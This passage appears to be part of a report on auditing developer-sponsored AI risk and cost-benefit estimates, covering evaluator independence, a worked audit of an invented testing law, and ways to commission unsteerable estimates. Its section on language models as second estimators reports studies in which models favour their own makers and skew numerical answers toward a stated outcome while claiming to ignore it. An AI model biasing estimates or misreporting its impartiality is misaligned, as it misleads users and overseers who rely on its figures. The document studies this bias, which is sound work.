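METR was more financially independent than SecureBio, but SecureBio's stated policy gave it more control over publication. An evaluator's funding is therefore a poor guide to how freely it can report. An outsider would have to compare SecureBio's policy with its contracts to confirm that the policy is accurate. Anthropic's February report acknowledges that SecureBio advised the company on how people might use AI to make chemical and biological weapons. If SecureBio reviews Anthropic's assessment of those risks, it will partly be checking assumptions it helped to form.

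Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Outside readers who had only the public evidence agreed that this was probably right, but criticised the evidence in much the same way as METR had. The decision depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The readers also estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside body to check this part of its assessment before release.

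The available comparisons for OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover their methods more than the accuracy of their ratings. Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can compare scores on these sets across companies and see sample questions, but developers often publish too little about their other tests for outsiders to interpret the results. Google DeepMind's results may therefore be the easiest of the three to check, although making a weapon takes much more than answering questions.

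For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without permission, covering the same month for all four companies. METR states that the companies had no information important to its conclusions removed, except where the report notes otherwise. The design resembles the bank study, in which several lenders rated the same borrower, but here one assessor applies one method to several developers. This removes differences in how developers describe themselves, though METR could still make the same error about all of them.

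Direct comparisons between a developer's test results and an outsider's are rare. One appears in the August report, where thezvi notes that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. If so, a developer that counted only the weaknesses it found itself would overestimate its safeguards, even if it reported every weakness it found.

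### Findings against the developer's interest

Anthropic published several findings in August 2026 that embarrassed it, which suggests that developers do not simply shade every estimate in their own favour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' or users' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it uncertain. Senior staff had argued for both ratings.

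The report also disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not covered the outside contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The February report had not included these contractors as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the biological and chemical risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

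Anthropic then had a Claude model screen the contractors' messages for misuse, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reasonable evidence that no disaster was in preparation, but if one in 20 of the 378 test conversations had been concerning, a random 30 would have missed all of them about a fifth of the time. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations the first screening missed. Anthropic concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

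METR could hardly have caught the error in February, even if it had reviewed the sections on weapons. Someone reviewing an argument can check whether the stated facts support the conclusion, but is unlikely to find a fact the developer doesn't know. An audit with access to the company's systems might have found the error. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can order an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, did not ask for one in August.

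Anthropic had its own model Mythos 5 review part of the August draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review disclosed the model's conflict of interest and called the text candid and largely faithful. But it also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A review by a developer's own model isn't independent, but this one drew on records that outside reviewers rarely see.

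The more an unwelcome finding hurts a developer, the stronger the evidence that the developer is honest. The higher misalignment rating brought Anthropic bad publicity but did not change its view that its work passes the cost-benefit test. OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, because a company earns nothing from an unreleased model. Some disclosures help the company that makes them. In CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. The cases are evidence that its models can do dangerous work, but reporting them also advertises Anthropic's ability to catch misuse and the stronger safeguards on its newer models.

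Other changes in August favoured Anthropic. Its old threshold for new biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker. The new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. A developer can have good reasons to rewrite a vague rule, and thezvi considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario. But changing a threshold just as its models approach it gives readers reason to suspect the developer's motives. The developer would be easier to trust if it reported results under both versions.

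Anthropic changed its evidence on automated research in ways that partly answer METR's criticisms. It now treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning sign, rather than looking only for full automation. It also added a test of how often a model can find the cause of past technical problems at the company. Its best internal model, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This test is more informative than a survey of 16 people, but the problems are internal and Anthropic chose the 85% figure, so outsiders still depend on its judgment. Anthropic now rates the risk "low", with less confidence than before.

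### Disclosure and criticism

Most of the evidence against Anthropic in these cases comes from Anthropic itself. Its August report has an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated summary, Anthropic decided not to release Model 2 because of safety concerns. Thezvi, who read the full report, considers that only one of several plausible reasons, another being that Anthropic may have built the model for specialised internal work.

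Judging developers by how many failures they publish would penalise candour. If two developers each have ten serious failures in a year, and one publishes eight while the other publishes one, the first will look eight times as careless. The size of the penalty depends on what readers assume about the company that publishes less. Thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. Thezvi's opinion of the company therefore improved slightly, which makes sense only if Anthropic left out nothing worse.

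Scoring every developer on the same list reduces this problem, because a developer then loses points for leaving out an item. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers this way. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers worked at SaferAI, whose main funder has also invested in Anthropic, but they published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were lenient. The scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company can break a commitment without losing points.

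The contractor gap shows how much a written policy can miss. Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same gap in their own systems. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others could have no such gap, not have looked for one, or have found one and not disclosed it.

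## Auditing a cost-benefit model step by step

A reader who distrusts a sponsored estimate can change its assumptions and see how the answer changes. Most of this work needs only the published report and a calculator. In the invented example below, a developer pays a consultancy to analyse the testing law from earlier sections, and the consultancy concludes that the law would cost society $1.8 billion a year more than it saves.

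### Restate the question and rebuild the headline figure

It helps to write down in one sentence what the analysis compares. The consultancy compares a year with the law to a year without it, and it attributes the cost of 50 tests to the law because the law covers 50 models a year. But developers already pay for outside tests of ten of those models, so the law adds only 40 tests. The consultancy's estimate of epidemic risk describes today's world, with those ten tests in place, so its analysis counts their cost but not their benefit.

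The next job is to reproduce the headline figure from the published inputs:

net benefit = (annual risk × share removed × cost of an epidemic) − extra tests × (cost per test + cost of delay)

= (0.6% × 25% × $800 billion) − 50 × ($20 million + $40 million)

= $1.2 billion − $3.0 billion = −$1.8 billion a year

The figures match here. A mismatch would mean a missing input or a mistake. A similar calculation showed that the €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act applied the high-risk rules to all AI spending.

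### List the inputs and who chose them

| Input | Consultancy's value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk of an epidemic | 0.6% | One of several published estimates |
| Share of that risk the tests remove | 25% | Survey of 20 of the developer's staff |
| Cost of an epidemic | $800 billion | 100,000 deaths at $8 million each |
| Extra tests per year | 50 | Consultancy's count of models covered |
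| Cost per test | $20 million | Developer's estimate |
| Cost of delay per model | $40 million | Developer's private sales data |

The developer supplied three of the six inputs, and the consultancy chose the other three. Those choices aren't neutral just because the sources are respectable. For example, Anterola and colleagues base their model of cyber risk on an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion a year in damage worldwide. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. An analyst who used the FBI's figure would also be citing a respectable source, but would start from a baseline about 30 times smaller. Readers can easily see this because Anterola and colleagues list the source of each main quantity. They add that their evidence is strongest for total damage and weakest for how much restricting access to a model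 would help.

Readers can list a model's inputs only if the analyst publishes them. The *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) gives health economists a checklist of 28 things to report, including the comparator and the reason for choosing it, the time horizon, every input with its range and source, and any role the funder had in designing, conducting or reporting the analysis.

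CHEERS covers how a study is reported, not the quality of its methods. The consultancy could comply with all 28 items, and disclose that the developer supplied half the inputs, without changing its answer. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage readers from turning the checklist into a score, since nobody has validated one.

Langley and colleagues go further and argue that CHEERS makes bias easier, partly because the journals that endorse it lack the staff and skill to challenge companies' models. They are right that good reporting does not prevent bias. But outsiders cannot replace a model's inputs with their own unless those inputs are published, so abandoning the checklist would mainly help sponsors with something to hide.

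Engineers have a similar problem with safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a conclusion. They want developers to build the argument while designing the system, not afterwards. For a cost-benefit model, the nearest equivalent is a dated analysis plan, which lets readers check whether the analyst chose the inputs before seeing the result. Under CHEERS, authors should disclose such a plan if they have one.

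### Replace the inputs one at a time, then together

The auditor now looks for values that don't come from the sponsor. Suppose an independent forecasting panel puts the annual risk at 0.75%, outside biosecurity experts think the tests would remove 32% of it, and testing laboratories quote $15 million a test. Economists with access to several companies' sales data put the cost of delay at $30 million a model. The auditor finds no reason to change the estimated cost of an epidemic.

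| Change | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (consultancy's estimate) | $1.20 billion | $3.00 billion | −$1.80 billion |
| Risk of 0.75% | $1.50 billion | $3.00 billion | −$1.50 billion |
| Tests remove 32% | $1.54 billion | $3.00 billion | −$1.46 billion |
| 40 extra tests | $1.20 billion | $2.40 billion | −$1.20 billion |
| $15 million a test | $1.20 billion | $2.75 billion | −$1.55 billion |
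| $30 million for delay | $1.20 billion | $2.50 billion | −$1.30 billion |
| All five | $1.92 billion | $1.80 billion | +$0.12 billion |

No single replacement rescues the law, but all five together do. The benefit per dollar of cost rises from $0.40 to $1.07, a factor of 2.67. None of the replacements looks dramatic. The risk rises by a quarter, the share removed by 28%, the number of tests falls by a fifth and the cost of each falls by a quarter. But the effects multiply:

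1.25 × 1.28 × (1 / 0.8) × (1 / 0.75) = 2.67

Carroll and colleagues found that outside reviewers' recalculations of this kind clearly influenced 47% of NICE's final appraisal documents. An AI auditor has less information, because there may be no outside figure for inputs such as the developer's private sales data. In that case, it is better to treat the input as unknown and calculate how low it would have to be to change the conclusion.

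Because auditors can steer a result as easily as sponsors can, they should write down their replacement values, with reasons, before putting any of them into the formula.

### Change the structure

Some choices concern what the model counts, so they don't appear in a list of inputs. The table starts from the corrected estimate, with all five replacements, and makes one structural change at a time.

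| Structural change | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| None | +$0.12 billion |
| Leave out $10 million a model in sales that rivals pick up | +$0.52 billion |
| Add $10 million a model in losses to users who have to wait | −$0.28 billion |
| Add smaller outbreaks, worth 10% more avoided harm | +$0.31 billion |
| Assume no benefit in the first two of ten years | −$0.26 billion |

The second and third rows concern whose costs count. If customers buy from a rival while a model is held back for testing, the developer loses a sale but society loses much less. But users may have valued the model at more than its price, and the developer's sales data would not include the extra value they lost.

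The time horizon and discount rate can change the result when costs and benefits arrive in different years. If laboratories need two years of practice before their tests reduce the risk, the law loses a total of $2.6 billion over ten years but gains $2.2 billion over 50. Applying a discount rate of 3% (shrinking future amounts by about 3% for each year of waiting) turns the 50-year gain into a loss of $0.6 billion. A sponsor could therefore get either answer without changing any of the six inputs. A 50-year forecast of AI testing would deserve little trust at any discount rate.

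Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, present a checklist of seven rules for questions like these, including "adopt an 'assumption hunting' attitude". Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, had proposed sensitivity auditing for models used in policy. It goes beyond sensitivity analysis because the auditor also asks who gains and loses, whose concerns the model leaves out, and whether the mathematics is there to impress. In one of their cases, a study of future food supply projected a cut of 438 million hectares in the world's farmland, although estimates of present farmland were uncertain by around 20%. Precision of that kind is easy to spot from the report alone.

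### Find the value at which the conclusion flips

The flip point of an input is the value at which costs equal benefits. It depends on the values of all the other inputs.

| Input | Consultancy's value | Independent value | Flip point, consultancy's other inputs | Flip point, independent other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk | 0.6% | 0.75% | 1.5% | 0.70% |
| Share removed | 25% | 32% | 62.5% | 30% |
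| Cost of an epidemic | $800 billion | $800 billion | $2,000 billion | $750 billion |
| Extra tests | 50 | 40 | 20 | 43 |
| Cost per test | $20 million | $15 million | None | $18 million |
| Cost of delay | $40 million | $30 million | $4 million | $33 million |

With the consultancy's other inputs, every flip point is far from the consultancy's estimate. Even if the tests were free, the law's costs would exceed its benefits, because delay alone would cost $2 billion. The developer could truthfully announce that the conclusion holds even if the risk is doubled. With the independent values, every flip point is close to the estimate, so a small disagreement about any input could reverse the result.

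A claim that a result is "robust" is weak evidence if the analyst varied one input at a time, because this method misses interactions between inputs and leaves most of the possible combinations untested. Lo Piano and colleagues found that most sensitivity analyses in studies of nutrition and public health use this method.

With flip points, the reader also doesn't need to know the true value. Someone deciding on the law only has to judge whether the risk is above or below 0.70%. Even that may be too hard, because 0.70% lies well inside Righetti's range for a similar risk. The audit shows that the $1.8 billion loss the consultancy calculated depends on its choices, but it doesn't show that the law is worth having.

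A sponsor can exploit that uncertainty too. Lo Piano and colleagues note that analysts usually understate uncertainty to make a prediction look precise, but that some overstate it to defeat a regulator's assessment. A developer whose $1.8 billion figure had collapsed might then argue that nobody knows enough to regulate. The reader should ask whether the developer would accept the same argument against an estimate that favoured it.

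### Check whether the choices lean one way

All five replaced values had made the law look worse. If each were equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of all five erring against the law would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

That calculation assumes the choices were independent, and they may not have been. An analyst who sincerely thinks regulation is expensive will tend to estimate every cost high, whoever funds the work. The count also depends on the auditor, who could look hard for choices that hurt the law and ignore those that help it. To guard against this, the auditor should record every choice, including those that went against the sponsor's interest. The auditor should also record how much each choice moves the result, because one large choice against the law can outweigh four small ones in its favour.

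The consultancy's other work is better evidence. If it used 40 extra tests and $15 million a test in a similar analysis for a safety philanthropy, its beliefs can't explain the difference. If it used 50 and $20 million for both clients, the slant probably comes from its own beliefs, and the developer may have hired a consultancy that already agreed with it.

### What the model file adds

A reader can do all the checks so far from the report alone. With the spreadsheet or code, they can also check whether the model calculates what the report describes. *TECH-VER* (Büyükkaramikli, Rutten-van Mölken and colleagues, 2019) gives a procedure for health models. The reviewer, preferably someone who didn't build the model, needs its sources, its documentation and a working copy with no hidden or locked parts.

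The easiest checks are black-box tests, in which the reviewer changes an input and compares the result with what it should be. In the example, if the safety tests remove none of the risk, the model should show a loss of exactly $3.0 billion, the full cost of the law. If it shows a loss of $2.7 billion, it is counting a $0.3 billion benefit that should not be there. The reviewer then reads the formulas cell by cell (white-box testing) and, if that doesn't explain the gap, rebuilds the calculation separately.

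Errors are common enough to justify an audit. Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models*, reviewed the 41 company submissions that NICE finished appraising in 2017. Only two had no reported errors, and about half had five or more. The most common types were mistakes in copying numbers and in logic. Every model had gone through some kind of validation, so knowing that a model was validated gives little assurance that it is free of errors.

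Few checklists address errors of this kind. *Technical validation of health economic models* examined 30 checklists and found that 22 focused on reporting or methods and only eight covered technical matters.

The consultancy's spreadsheet would pass every technical check in TECH-VER, because its arithmetic is correct and its bias is in the inputs. The auditor may learn more by comparing it with earlier versions of the file. If the estimated cost of delay rose from $30 million in March to $40 million a week after the developer read a draft, the auditor knows to ask about that input.

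### Running every reasonable version

With the model file, a reader can also run every reasonable combination of choices, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. In the example, five inputs with two candidate values each give 32 combinations. The law passes only in the combination that uses all five independent values, so the developer could announce that 31 of 32 versions support its conclusion.

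Now suppose a safety philanthropy adds its own preferred values: a risk of 0.9%, 40% of it removed, 30 extra tests, $10 million a test and $20 million for delay. There are now 243 combinations, and the law passes in 135. The added values raise the pass rate from 3% to 56%, even though nobody has learned more about testing.

*IPMAN (2026)*, a paper on displaying such analyses, describes a disagreement about their purpose. Some researchers want a single verdict from all the estimates, while others want to know which choices matter. The second purpose suits an audit better. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research (2025)*, for example, researchers re-ran an earlier study in many reasonable ways, and only a few matched its findings. All of its hypotheses held only when the analysis used a 45-day period, so a reader would know to question that choice.

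AI agents have made this work cheap. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used them to examine ten published studies for tens of dollars each. One agent listed the possible choices, another removed invalid ones before anyone saw a result, a third ran what remained and a fourth checked the work. Depending on the paper, the finding kept its direction and statistical significance in 0% to 78% of the valid versions. In five of the ten papers, the authors had said their finding was robust, but their own data did not support this.

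In a pilot, Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data, and the agents explored fewer approaches than human researchers had. Different model families also consistently favored particular measures. An auditor who uses one company's model to list the reasonable choices may therefore miss those the model rarely makes.

Gao and Xiao's agents could reject some choices on statistical grounds, but the bigger obstacle for AI safety estimates is that no statistical rule can determine whether outside tests remove 25% or 32% of a risk that nobody has measured.

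### Auditing surveys and expert panels

When an input comes from a survey of opinions, the reader needs to see the questionnaire as well as the average. The consultancy's 25% came from 20 of the developer's staff, who chose among five bands.

| Share of risk removed | Staff | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2 | 5% |
| 10–20% | 4 | 15% |
| 20–30% | 8 | 25% |
| 30–40% | 4 | 35% |
| Over 40% | 2 | 45% |

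The answer options limit how high the average can go. Two people chose "over 40%", and the consultancy counted each as 45%. If both had meant 80%, the average would be 28.5%.

Following up with respondents can change the average further. Suppose two of the eight people in the middle band had first chosen "over 40%", but moved after a manager asked whether they had understood the question. Counting them at 80% too would raise the average to 34%. They may have misunderstood, but this follow-up was as one-sided as the one in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. Contacting everyone, or a random selection, would catch mistakes in both directions.

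The question's framing is a separate problem. It began "Given our existing safeguards", which encourages a low answer. It also covered only the developer's own models, whereas the law covers the models of all developers, including those with weaker safeguards. The staff may have answered accurately, but the consultancy used their answer for a question they weren't asked.

The sample is the hardest to fix. With 20 answers spread like these, random error is about five points either way, but that margin applies only to what the developer's other staff might say. Asking 200 employees instead of 20 still wouldn't show what outside experts think.

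Structured expert judgement is designed to avoid these faults. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives an estimate with a low and a high value, sees the others' estimates and reasons, discusses them with the group, and then revises in private. The revised estimates are then averaged. The private rounds make it harder for a senior person to sway the group. Anterola and colleagues, who set the values in their cyber model themselves, say a mature version should use IDEA estimates together with incident data and audited measurements of safeguards.

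No protocol can make up for a sponsor choosing experts for their views. A reader should check who chose the experts, how many declined, and how each participant answered. If half the experts said 5% and half said 45%, and the consultancy published only the 25% average, that figure would not match any expert's view.

### Discounting for the sponsor

Instead of auditing each model, a reader could correct every sponsored estimate by a standard amount. Setting that amount would require many pairs of estimates of the same measure, one funded by a developer and one independent. The correction would come from the average difference between their logarithms:

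correction = exp(average of [ln(independent estimate) − ln(developer-funded estimate)])

Suppose 40 such pairs exist for the benefit per dollar of various safety rules, and the average difference is 0.40. The correction is e^0.40, or about 1.5, the same as the rough correction for company-sponsored studies in medicine. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average correction is fairly certain, between about 1.3 and 1.7. But the right correction for the next single report could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 4, so even a well-measured average is of little use for correcting one report. Nobody has 40 such pairs for AI safety.

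A blanket discount would also treat honest and biased work alike, so a developer would gain nothing by funding an honest analysis. The consultancy estimated $0.40 of benefit per dollar of cost. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives $0.60, which is still far below the audited $1.07. If another developer had funded an analysis that used the independent values from the start and reported $1.07, the same correction would raise it to about $1.60 and make a marginal law look excellent.

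Sponsors would also adapt. A developer that wanted a corrected estimate of $0.40 could aim for $0.27 before the correction. Another could fund the study through a foundation to avoid being labeled a developer. The correction would also have to change direction whenever the developer's interests did.

Under a milder rule, reviewers would use the sponsor's identity to decide how closely to check an estimate and how wide a range to put around it, but would leave the central estimate unchanged. They could narrow the range if the analyst published the model and the sponsor had no say over the inputs. This gives sponsors a reason to be transparent, which a flat discount doesn't.

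### Language models as second estimators

An auditor can use language models to get a quick second estimate of almost any input. In 2025 Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with California's privacy rules and the federal reporting rule. All three models' estimates were much higher than the official ones. For risk assessments under the California rules, the ten-year costs from Claude and Grok were about ten times the official cost. Rinehart's totals seem to contain the misplaced decimal described earlier, so the ratio is more useful than the dollar amounts, provided the same error affects both the official and the model-based totals.

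Rinehart calls all of the estimates heroic but suggests that the official ones may be systematically too low. Nobody compared either set with what companies later spent, so there is no evidence that the models were more accurate. Agreement among the three models is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text and were given the same role. A human compliance officer has reasons to ask for plenty of hours, and a model imitating one may do the same. The total costs of older American rules were also more often below the government's forecast than above it, which is evidence against Rinehart's suggestion. A fair test would use rules whose actual costs became known only after the models' training ended.

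The models are also developers' products, and there is now good evidence that some favour their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies for their views on 206 negative news stories about those companies, asking in 25 different ways. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. The preregistered analysis accounted for some models answering more favourably than others in general and some stories being worse than others.

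| Company | Partiality towards own company |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear effect |

A score of 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the rest. The effects are modest, and at all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model showed the smallest one. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the effect.

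An effect on numerical estimates matters more for an audit. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Some models may have taken the question to be about the named company's prospects, which would partly justify the different answers. But two recent Claude models also favoured Anthropic in a version of the question where the company's name was plainly irrelevant.

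Betley and colleagues also found a bias that could affect estimates of safety measures even when no company is named. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers on the side that led to a donation about 90% of the time, where an unbiased model would do so about half the time. The Claude models' reasoning often included claims that the donation was being ignored. The researchers had developed most of the tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies. The results suggest that an auditor shouldn't tell a model which answer would save a law, and shouldn't rely on a model's claims to be impartial.

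Neither study asked models to estimate the cost or benefit of an AI rule, but an auditor can adapt the method. In the example, the auditor would ask a model to estimate the cost of delay 150 times, naming the model's own maker as the affected developer in 50 prompts, a rival in another 50 and no developer in the rest. If the estimates averaged $36 million with the maker named and $30 million in each of the other two cases, naming the maker would have added $6 million, and the auditor should discard that model's estimate.

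A model could pass the test and still be biased. A law that burdens every developer could trigger a bias that all the companies' models share, and swapping names would not reveal it. In the only two comparisons with human estimates so far, models gave higher compliance costs than officials did and, in SaferAI's work on ransomware, a lower total risk than human experts did. Both differences would suit a developer that opposed regulation, but two cases, with no true values to compare them with, are far too few to establish a pattern.

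Language models are safer to use for work that a person can check, such as finding an input the analyst left out, tracing a figure to its source or testing a spreadsheet's formulas. In the example, finding the ten voluntary tests with a language model would have corrected the estimate by $0.6 billion, and the auditor could have confirmed the tests from the developers' announcements.

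## Commissioning an estimate that the payer cannot steer

An audit can correct a sponsored estimate only after the figure is in circulation, but a government, foundation or developer can prevent many of its faults before signing a contract. It has to decide who selects the analyst, where the money comes from, what the analyst may see, what to settle before the work begins, who can withhold or edit the result, and who checks it.

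### What separation costs

A payer could rule out steering by having no contact with the analyst, but for AI this would often make the estimate worse, because developers hold the test results, usage records and knowledge of unreleased models that a good estimate needs. METR drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025. For its later review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) asked the company more than two dozen questions.

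Suppose the testing law from earlier sections would really lower the annual risk of an epidemic by 0.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.25 points at which it pays for itself. The payer can choose among three analysts, whose estimates follow a bell curve. Each analyst's typical error combines bias (how far the average estimate is from the truth) with scatter (the standard deviation of the estimates):

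typical error = √(bias² + scatter²)

| Analyst | Average estimate | Scatter | Typical error | Chance of wrongly rejecting the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without the developer's data | 0.30 points | 0.20 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Analyst under the developer's control, with the data | 0.20 points | 0.05 | 0.11 | 84% |
| Outsider with the data | 0.30 points | 0.05 | 0.05 | 16% |

The developer's analyst is usually closer to the truth than the uninformed outsider, but is twice as likely to get the decision wrong, because the bias pushes the estimate below the break-even point. If the law really removed 0.6 points, the same bias would do no harm, because the developer's analyst would almost never reject the law. The uninformed outsider would reject it about 4% of the time. Full separation is therefore most worthwhile in close cases.

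An outside analyst with the developer's data does best when the decision is close, so the payer should try to get the developer's information to the analyst without giving the developer control. This is hard because a developer that chooses which data to hand over can bias the outside analyst too.

### Who selects the analyst

The payer or the developer usually chooses who reviews the estimate. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had the company choose its own external reviewers after consulting its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. On 29 April, the trust gained the power to approve the choice, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can now refuse a reviewer who looks too lenient, but the company still draws up the list of candidates.

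The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also bars the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them from having a financial interest in Anthropic. None of those people can have a family member, partner or housemate at the company. These conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than most journals' disclosure rules, but they don't mention a reviewer's donors, who may own shares in Anthropic. The policy also warns against teams whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so an evaluator that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could argue that it passes.

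Other arrangements also let developers choose their auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed with the White House in September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, so management can't easily hide a bad result. Having that committee hire the auditor too would be an easy improvement.

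The law requires little more. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls on signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a company searches and finds nobody qualified. California's SB 53, as passed the same year, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any.

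Assigning evaluators at random takes the choice away from the developer. In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluators. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, particularly where the stakes are high.

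Suppose five qualified evaluators would estimate the testing law's effect at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points, and the two lowest estimates would each lead to rejecting the law. A developer that opposed the law would hire the evaluator with the lowest estimate, and a philanthropy that supported it would hire the one with the highest. Choosing one evaluator at random favours neither funder, but leaves a 40% chance of rejecting the law. Choosing three at random and averaging their estimates cuts that chance to 20%, but costs three times as much.

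Developers can also influence a random draw if they decide which evaluators are on the list. The list is short, too, as the June framework acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. Evaluators also need to be matched to their fields, since sending a biosecurity laboratory to assess automated research would waste expertise. For now, drawing at random from the two or three qualified groups in each field is probably the most anyone could manage.

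### Where the money comes from

"There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation", as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices, gives an appendix to the risks of having the audited company pay and to the alternatives. (*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also sets out graded levels of assurance, so that a reader can tell a light check from a deep one.)

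Direct payment by the developer is quick, and it makes the company that creates a risk pay to measure it. But an analyst who wants more work from the developer may feel pressure to produce the estimate it prefers. A fixed-fee contract for several years that the developer can't cancel reduces this pressure, though the analyst will still think about renewal as the contract nears its end.

Large evaluators depend less on any one client but may have other interests. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it presumably gains when its customers think the models are safe.

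A pooled industry fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. The June framework proposes such a fund as one possible safeguard, along with disclosure of funding and equity and a cooling-off period before evaluators can take jobs with developers. A pool's effectiveness depends on how companies pay into it. If five developers with AI revenues of $30 billion, $10 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion contribute in proportion, the largest supplies 60% of the money. If it can also leave at any time, it has nearly as much power over the evaluators as a direct client would. A compulsory levy solves that problem, but the developers would still share an interest in low estimates of risk, so they shouldn't run the fund. A pool should also be combined with random assignment and repeat checks, as it was in Gujarat.

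Governments can pay for estimates from taxes and, with the right law, compel companies to give access. So far they mostly rely on companies' consent. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that the US government will evaluate new models under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which the Trump administration renegotiated from Biden-era versions. An agency that has proposed a rule also has a stake in the estimate of that rule, so a national audit office or a statistics agency would be a better body to commission it.

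Philanthropic money doesn't depend on sales, and it can pay for questions that no company wants answered. To avoid picking a like-minded analyst, a foundation could provide the money and let a science agency choose the analyst. The foundation would give up only its influence.

### Two teams on one shared model

A commissioner can hire two teams with opposed sponsors instead of looking for a neutral payer, and make both teams use the same spreadsheet. The shared spreadsheet matters because differences in model structure kept researchers from tracing the NICE disagreements to particular inputs.

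A shared model makes it possible to see how much each disputed input changes the estimate. For the audit example, the last column gives the change in the law's annual net benefit if the developer's team replaces that one input with the philanthropy's and keeps the rest of its own.

| Input | Developer's team | Philanthropy's team | Change in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk of an epidemic | 0.6% | 0.9% | +$0.60 billion |
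| Share of risk removed | 25% | 40% | +$0.72 billion |
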